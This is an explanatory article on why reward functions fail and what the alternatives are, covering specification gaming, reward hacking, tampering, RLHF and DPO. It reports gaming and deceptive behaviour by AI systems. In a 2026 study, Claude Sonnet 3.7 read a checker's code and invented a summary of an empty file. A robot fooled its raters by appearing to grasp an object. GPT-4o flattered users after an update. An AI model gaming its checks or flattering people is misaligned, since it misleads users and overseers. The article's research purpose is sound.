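# The difficulty of specifying rewards, and the alternatives to training models by reward

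## What reward training and conditioning are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers have long used the method on games and robots, and they now use it on the leading language models. It works only as well as the reward function does, and the standard example of a reward function that failed comes from a boat-racing game.

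OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a team trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. The team assumed that a high score would go with good racing, so it trained the program on the score. The program learned to keep its boat in an isolated lagoon, turning in a large circle and knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players did.

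The word "goal" can refer to several things that were distinct in this episode. Winning the race was the intended objective, which is what the designers wanted, whether or not anyone had written it down. The game score was the proxy reward, the number that training actually raised, standing in for the objective. The circling came from a policy, which is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which a program picks its next action. The training didn't malfunction, and it produced a policy that was better than people at collecting the proxy reward but useless at racing.

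Rewarding the boat for hitting targets along the route looked like a reasonable way to teach it to follow the route. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant outcome easier to learn. The problem also depended on the course, which had targets that reappeared and a lagoon to circle in. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the boat would probably never have learned to circle on a different layout, and that nobody can judge a reward function apart from the environment in which the program will collect the reward.

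### How a reward changes a policy

The learning runs in a loop. At each step the program is in some state, which for the boat is roughly the current positions of the boats and targets. The policy picks an action, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function outputs a number. The return is the sum of those numbers from a given moment onwards, often with later rewards counting for a little less. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

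One large family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, does this very directly. In OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of documentation for programmers, the key idea takes one sentence: raise the probability of actions that lead to higher return, and lower the probability of the rest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives it as a formula:

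$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that one training step makes to them. The policy gives action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The term beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ measures how well things turned out. The step makes the action more likely when $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative, and the size of $\Psi_t$ affects how far the parameters move.

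In practice $\Psi_t$ usually measures the outcome against a baseline. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a maths problem, and an automatic checker gives 1 to the only correct answer and 0 to the others. In one variant that Lambert describes, the baseline for each answer is the average score of the other three. The correct answer then gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. This variant applies the same number to every word of an answer, so the update reinforces everything in the correct answer, including any lucky guess or pointless aside.

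The grader (the formula, test suite, person or other model that produces the score) affects this calculation only through $\Psi_t$. The calculation does not include the intended objective. The method also learns only from actions the policy has tried, so an action that happens to score well early in training can come to dominate the policy's behavior. Policies typically become less random as training proceeds, and according to the OpenAI documentation, they can get stuck exploiting rewards they have already found.

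### The stages of training a language model

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a passage, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This makes the model a policy even before it is trained on rewards, and Lambert maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto it almost term by term.

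| Term | The boat | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions of the boats and targets | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A steering move | The next token |
| Policy | The rule for choosing the next move | The probabilities for the next token |
| Episode | One run of the game | One prompt and the whole response |
| Reward | Points for each target | Usually one score for the whole response |

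Training by reward comes late, after pretraining. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web text and acquires most of its knowledge and fluency. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model will supply a likely continuation, which might be just a name or a name followed by the rest of an essay.

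Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction task on different text. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model further on them, so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. According to Lambert, about 10,000 such examples were enough around the time ChatGPT came out. *Lecture 1*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, shows how a finished model responds to the words about 2006. Tülu 3, whose developers published their full recipe, replies with a complete sentence naming George W. Bush, then adds the dates of his two terms.

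The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an output. The reward model then scores new responses, and reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce responses that score higher. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that later work followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage. They do this because the reward model is itself a proxy, and without the penalty the model being trained may drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, much as the boat drifted into the lagoon.

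The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and the result is the reward. In Tülu 3 this was a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts, after a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on it far more for its reasoning model R1. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained the model on checked tasks until results on a range of benchmarks levelled off, and filtered the model's own output to help build about 800,000 examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. It then finished with more reinforcement learning on a mixture of checked tasks and human preferences.

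By 2026, developers followed this order less strictly. Several now train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then train a single model to combine their skills. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists. The share of computing power used for reward training has also risen quickly, so more now depends on the graders being right.

### Names for what goes wrong

Specification gaming is the broadest of the terms. Krakovna and colleagues apply it to any behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task but misses the intended outcome, such as a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers. The specification can be a prompt or a reward function. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models several small tasks, including summarising an article from a file that turned out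 to be empty. An automatic check looked only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, read the checking code and then made up a summary of the missing article. The model was not being trained or rewarded during the test.

Reward hacking is the narrower problem of raising the proxy reward without achieving what the proxy was meant to measure, as the boat did. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea exact by comparing the proxy with a "true" reward that captures the intended objective. The proxy and true reward are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and each clean room has a value of 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and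 the kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the attic alone at 1 and the other two rooms together at 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so the omission is harmless. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but it takes some arithmetic to find out which omissions are safe.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers reserve the term "reward hacking" for training, while others apply it to any exploited evaluation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses it for the exploitation of evaluation mechanisms such as test harnesses. The narrower sense, limited to training, is more useful because it distinguishes what training reinforces from what a model does afterwards.

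In reward tampering, the program interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough program could use the bug to set its own score. The boat did not tamper with its reward, since it earned every point under the rules of the game. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but they consider the boundary imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the effects show up in the state.

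Goal misgeneralisation is a different kind of failure, because it can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, so the program earned reward by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The program followed that bot too, steering competently round the obstacles while its reward fell further below zero, even though it could observe each penalty. The researchers count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the program still acts competently, so they exclude a test in which they turned its view upside down and it got stuck.

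Specification gaming comes from a fault in the description of the task, reward hacking from a fault in the reward as a measure, reward tampering from the program's access to the scoring system, and goal misgeneralisation from what the program learned from a sound reward.

### Conditioning

The OpenAI post on the boat also suggested training the program on recordings of people playing instead of on the score. Nearly all players try to finish the race, so the program would too, and nobody would have to define good racing. A base model applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It imitates human writing of every quality, so the practical problem is getting it to produce the kind we want.

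Conditioning means drawing outputs from a model's distribution after restricting or reweighting that distribution by some stated fact. The simplest such fact is that the text begins with a given prompt. If the prompt is "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model's continuation is drawn only from texts that begin with those words, so "George" becomes a very probable next word, though it is rarely the next word in general. Conditioning doesn't change the model's parameters or score its outputs. A prompt can also set a standard for the continuation, which will tend to read like a medical textbook if the prompt is the heading and first lines of one.

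But a prompt can only fix particular words, and much of what people want from a text, such as that readers find it kind or that the program in it runs, can't be specified that way. Someone could sample many texts and keep the ones that pass, but this takes more samples as passing texts become rarer, and it again requires a grader to decide which ones pass. Developers can also train a model on examples labelled with their scores and then ask for a high score. In theory, reward training with the KL penalty also reweights the starting model's distribution, so it is more similar to conditioning than it appears.

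In conditioning, the stated fact can be as poor a proxy for what people want as a reward score. For example, the condition "this answer received top marks" fits both honest work and successful cheating.

Two questions remain. Why is the score so hard to get right, even for designers who know about the boat? And can people direct a model that already has the abilities they need without relying on a score, or is it just as hard to say what they want through prompts, labels and demonstrations?

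## Why hand-written reward functions miss what their designers intend

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a mug across a room within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The reward function has to be a formula, so the designer writes one that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use this example to distinguish the ideal specification (the intended objective), the design specification (the proxy reward) and the revealed specification (what the robot actually does).

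By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases of specification gaming. Four mistakes recur in cases like these: designers leave out something they care about, describe the outcome they want too loosely, reward progress even when it never leads to the goal, or believe something false about the environment. A single project can contain several of these mistakes.

### Omitted considerations

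*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a reward omits some of what a person cares about. In the model, the person cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy reward depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and the total value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality is harder and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy reward.

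Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total value of 18. Raising the proxy might bring all four attributes to 5. The total is then 20, which is better for the designers. But the proxy is only 10 and can still rise. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy peaks with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total value is then 14.1, lower than the initial 18.

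The omitted attributes end up at their minimum because any diversity that remained could be traded for a little more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under two conditions, enough optimisation of any incomplete proxy takes the world's value below any given level. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value and uses more resources. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to reduce value that much. The house-cleaning robot of the previous section doesn't meet the second condition, since ignoring the kitchen could reduce the value to its owner by at most 1.

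There are two remedies in the same model. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and nobody has listed them. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision, so a proxy that is sound at first can become harmful if it isn't revised.

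*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such a reward to an employment contract, which never covers every eventuality. Workers fill the gaps with their community's sense of what is wrongful, but a robot has only the formula. The paper urges researchers to treat misspecification as a fundamental problem rather than the result of poor engineering. Omissions may also be the mistakes that take longest to surface. Rudner and Toner point out that engineers usually catch a robot exploiting a simulator bug well before release, while a social media company may optimise engagement at full scale for years before the effects of extremist content become apparent.

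### Outcomes described too loosely

A designer can know the right outcome and still write down a condition that other outcomes satisfy. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else matched this goal exactly, but random movements were so unlikely to stack the bricks that the arm learned nothing. The team added smaller rewards, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only be there if the arm was holding it.

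In one version of a brick-stacking task, the designers calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face, which is high off the table when the brick is upside down. They suggest that a fuller description of the goal would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily forget these conditions until they see the arm flip a brick.

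The arm also surprised the team by grasping the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another case, it held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The team was eventually able to use the exact reward by changing where each attempt started. They began attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm was often close to success. With the plain reward of 1 or 0, the arm learned to stack reliably within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This removed the need for a looser reward but required someone or something that could already stack bricks.

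Loosely specified rewards also cause trouble outside computing. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. It stored litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, earning a fish for each one.

### Rewards for partial progress

The Lego team needed intermediate rewards because the final one was too rare to learn from. The boat's points for hitting targets had a similar purpose, as did the rewards in a much earlier bicycle experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes an attempt to get a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that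 the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Suppose each step towards the goal earns a reward of 1, each step away earns 0, and the program starts 20 steps from the goal. Riding straight there earns 20 and ends the episode. Riding in a loop with four steps towards the goal and four steps away earns 4 per lap, so the program passes 20 on its sixth lap and can keep collecting reward forever.

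Making later rewards count for less reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, endless circling is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 18. A bonus for arriving would have to be about 40 to make the ride the better choice.

Subtracting 1 for each step away would fix this case, because a lap would then earn 4 − 4 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising that state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the original reward,

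$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the 0.99 in the example above. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1, and a loop through states A, B and C and back to A earns

$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = 0$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a loop of any length earns nothing. With discounting, the extra reward over $n$ steps is

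$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the program does along the way. For a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero and gets the same total. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

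For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the goal, which is −20 at the start. With discounting, a program that circles forever and one that rides straight to the goal both collect 20 in extra reward. The second scores higher only because it also earns the original reward for arriving.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any other kind of reward for moving between states may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment. In an example from Brown University slides (2024), a soccer robot receives an extra reward for getting the ball, and it could earn so much by touching the ball that scoring goals hardly matters.

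The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly training finds it. Klassen notes that an ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, which would make learning easy, but a designer who knew those numbers would have little need for training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the benefit also depends on the program's initial estimates of its returns and on the size of the original rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee. Because the method preserves the ranking of policies, it does not correct mistakes in the original reward.

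### False assumptions about the environment

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and no capacitors. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs and breeds new ones from those that score best on a fitness function, the equivalent of a reward function. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, which failed because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He then rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to get the process started.

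Ten of 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency of 25 kHz. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

The experimenters gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below, so that a circuit could not score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. But they did not anticipate interference from the computers. They also did not expect one circuit to rely on the oscilloscope measuring it for an electrical path to ground, or others to stop oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

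The radio circuits exploited both a false assumption and a reward for partial progress, since the designers rewarded a strong signal as a step towards oscillation. Other reward functions failed because of a false assumption alone. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

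Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases, which can look like bugs, come from the designer's simplified picture of the environment and so can occur in real environments too. They say a system for routing real traffic could equally exploit a security flaw in the road network's software. The evolved radio supports their argument, because it was a physical circuit in a physical room.

### When a proxy is entirely safe

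Someone who avoids all these mistakes may still have to settle for an approximate reward, or proxy. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They considered all stochastic policies, which can pick actions with any probabilities, and proved that a proxy is unhackable over this set in only two cases. Either the proxy and the true reward are equivalent, meaning they rank every policy identically, or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

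The cleaning robot's proxy that omitted only the kitchen was safe as long as the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it can fail when the robot cleans rooms with some probability. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, the expected proxy reward and the expected value to the owner are both 0.6. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, the expected proxy reward falls to 0.5 while the expected value to the owner rises to 1.5.

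The proof is easiest for a program that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose a policy, then follow that policy throughout. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy scores highest on both rewards, and another scores lowest on both. Rescale the rewards so that these scores are 1 and 0. A program that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise scores $\lambda$ on both rewards.

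Suppose another policy scores 0.3 on the proxy and 0.7 on the true reward. A fair coin scores 0.5 on both, so switching from the policy to the coin raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which makes the pair hackable after all. The same argument works whenever a policy's two scores differ. Every policy must therefore have the same score on both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent.

An ordinary policy has no memory of a coin toss, because it looks only at the current state. For these policies the proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

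$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted. Plotted against these visit counts, a reward is an evenly sloping hillside. Two rewards that are not equivalent slope in different directions. Wherever a policy has room to change slightly in every direction, some small change goes up one slope and down the other.

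That last step shows which restrictions on the policies would help. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes. It stops applying when the set of policies is finite, as is the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. If at least two policies in a finite set differ in their visit counts, every reward has a nontrivial proxy that is not equivalent to it and cannot be hacked.

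Skalse and colleagues find a safe proxy by gradually changing the true reward into another that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before they change places, and stopping at the first tie gives the safe proxy. This offers little reassurance about policy-gradient training, which usually adjusts stochastic policies.

Even with a finite set, whether a proxy is safe can depend on small differences in what the rooms are worth. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a proxy that counts all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 together.

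The theorem rules out a guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimise, but it does not predict that optimising one will fail. Its definition of hackability is symmetric, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a program that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, an outcome designers do not need to guard against. The theorem also does not quantify the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does describe large losses, but only for attributes that compete in the way their model requires. The two results are a good reason to limit how hard one optimises a proxy, but they provide little basis for estimating how often real training will go wrong.

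### Tasks that no reward can express

Sometimes no correct reward function exists, unlike in the cases so far, where one existed even if nobody wrote it down. Skalse and colleagues' smallest example is an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them. Only 12 of those rankings correspond to any reward function.

A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such rewards cannot express some tasks, whether the designer states the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole sequences of events.

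One example works like the logical operation "exclusive or". A program visits two states and has the same two actions in each, and the designer wants it to use each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are therefore action 1 then action 2, and action 2 then action 1. Suppose a reward makes both policies optimal. An optimal policy takes a best action in every state it reaches, so both actions must be best in each state. Taking action 1 twice is then optimal too, although the designer wanted to rule it out. For the same reason, if a designer wants a robot on a grid to pick any direction and keep to it, no reward based on position alone can make all of those policies optimal without also making some that change direction optimal.

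Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that efficiently find a suitable reward in a finite environment or establish that none exists. They ran one on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. They showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know exactly where the program will operate.

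These results bear on the reward hypothesis, the long-standing idea that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) answers some of the counterexamples. In one, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Because the policies produce identical experience, the paper treats this preference as breaking a basic assumption about what a goal is. It also reports that follow-up work by Abel and colleagues resolved a counterexample by constructing new states. For the robot on the grid, for example, a reward for matching the direction of its first move becomes Markov if the state records that direction.

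Another defence is that a reward can make any single behaviour optimal. For a deterministic policy, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But this requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knows that could demonstrate the behaviour instead. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds three classes of task to the critics' case: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters as well as the average result, and modal tasks, which concern what a program could do as well as what it does.

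The defenders seem right that a rich enough state removes much of the difficulty. This limit also had little to do with the historical failures. The boat's designers could have rewarded it for finishing the race, and the Lego team had written down an exact reward before they tried the others.

### How people choose rewards in practice

The exact reward is often too rare to learn from, as it was for the Lego arm, so designers replace it with one that is given more often and adjust that by hand until the results look good. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) confirmed in computational experiments that people can overfit a reward function to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. A reward adjusted many times may therefore suit that algorithm without describing the task well, and it may fail with a different algorithm.

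They then observed expert practitioners designing rewards under controlled conditions and again found overfitting. The experts typically set each reward by judging how good an action was in a given state. This often led to an invalid specification, because training maximises the sum of the rewards and not each reward separately. The bicycle's reward has this flaw. Giving 1 for moving closer and 0 for moving away looks sensible at each step, and the mistake appears only when someone adds up the rewards for a full lap.

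Reward values are hard to choose even for a designer who considers the total reward. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers on the difficulty of assigning a penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A household robot needs such penalties because its reward function determines how many scuffs are worth a faster delivery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017 to account for the mistakes designers will make when writing rewards. As Rudner and Toner explain it, the system treats the written reward as one piece of evidence about what is good, rather than as a definitive statement of it. The system infers which objectives could have led someone to write that reward for the situations they had in mind.

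Suppose the designer of the mug robot pictured only bare floors. They would have written the same formula whether or not they objected to the robot driving over electric cables, so the formula is no evidence of what they want it to do about cables. A robot that takes this into account has reason to go round a cable or wait for instructions, whereas an ordinary robot would drive straight over it. Rudner and Toner report that this approach has produced more cautious behaviour and more readiness to accept correction.

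They also warn that methods of this kind are difficult or expensive to apply widely and come with no guarantee. Uncertainty about the objective helps only if at least one of the possible objectives covers what the designer forgot. For example, the robot has no reason to avoid cables if none of the possible objectives involves them.

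## Rewards learned from human judgement, and what stronger optimisation does to them

Most people can recognise a backflip, but few could write a formula for one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two attempts to teach the movement to a simulated robot. In one, researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that combined backward rotation, height and speed. The robot learned to flip, though not elegantly. In the other, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot flipped more gracefully than with the formula.

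The method came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes two other drawbacks of demonstrations. A program trained on them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives fast may want a self-driving car to be more cautious.

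A person can't score everything a program does, because training may take thousands of hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1 percent of what the program did, trained a reward model on their choices, and used the model's predictions as the reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

In each comparison, a person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them a tie or declines to compare them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

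To turn choices into numbers, they used the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent for a lead of 1 and 95 percent for a lead of 3. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

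The reward model starts by assigning arbitrary rewards. The error for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1, the error is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

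With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. On one task, with a four-legged robot, human judgement worked better than comparisons generated from the task's own reward function, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the program never learned to clear the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

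For a language model, the two clips become two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective for the reinforcement learning that follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from that starting model. Besides limiting drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, the penalty stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

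$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and one scores 2 points higher. With $\tau = 1$, the better one ends up $e^2$ or about 7 times as likely as the other. With $\tau = 0.5$, it ends up about 55 times as likely. The formula has the same shape as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior.

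### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The difference depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to the two responses. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model itself to predict people's choices, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

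Suppose $\tau$ is 1, and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B. The ratios are 2 and ½, so their logs differ by $\log 4$, and the formula predicts that people prefer A 80 percent of the time. If people prefer A more often than that, training raises A's probability further relative to B's.

DPO needs no sampling from the language model during training. In tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as reinforcement learning. But it still has an implicit reward, the logarithm of the probability ratio, which is fitted to the same comparisons under the same assumptions about how people choose. If raters preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, a model trained by DPO would learn that preference too.

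### Where human judgements mislead

The 2017 experiments had already produced a simulated robot that fooled its raters. It was supposed to grasp objects, but OpenAI reports that it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters approved, and the reward model learned to predict their approval. The researchers noticed the trick and understood it, so they were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

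People can also prefer a response for bad reasons, even when they can see it clearly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

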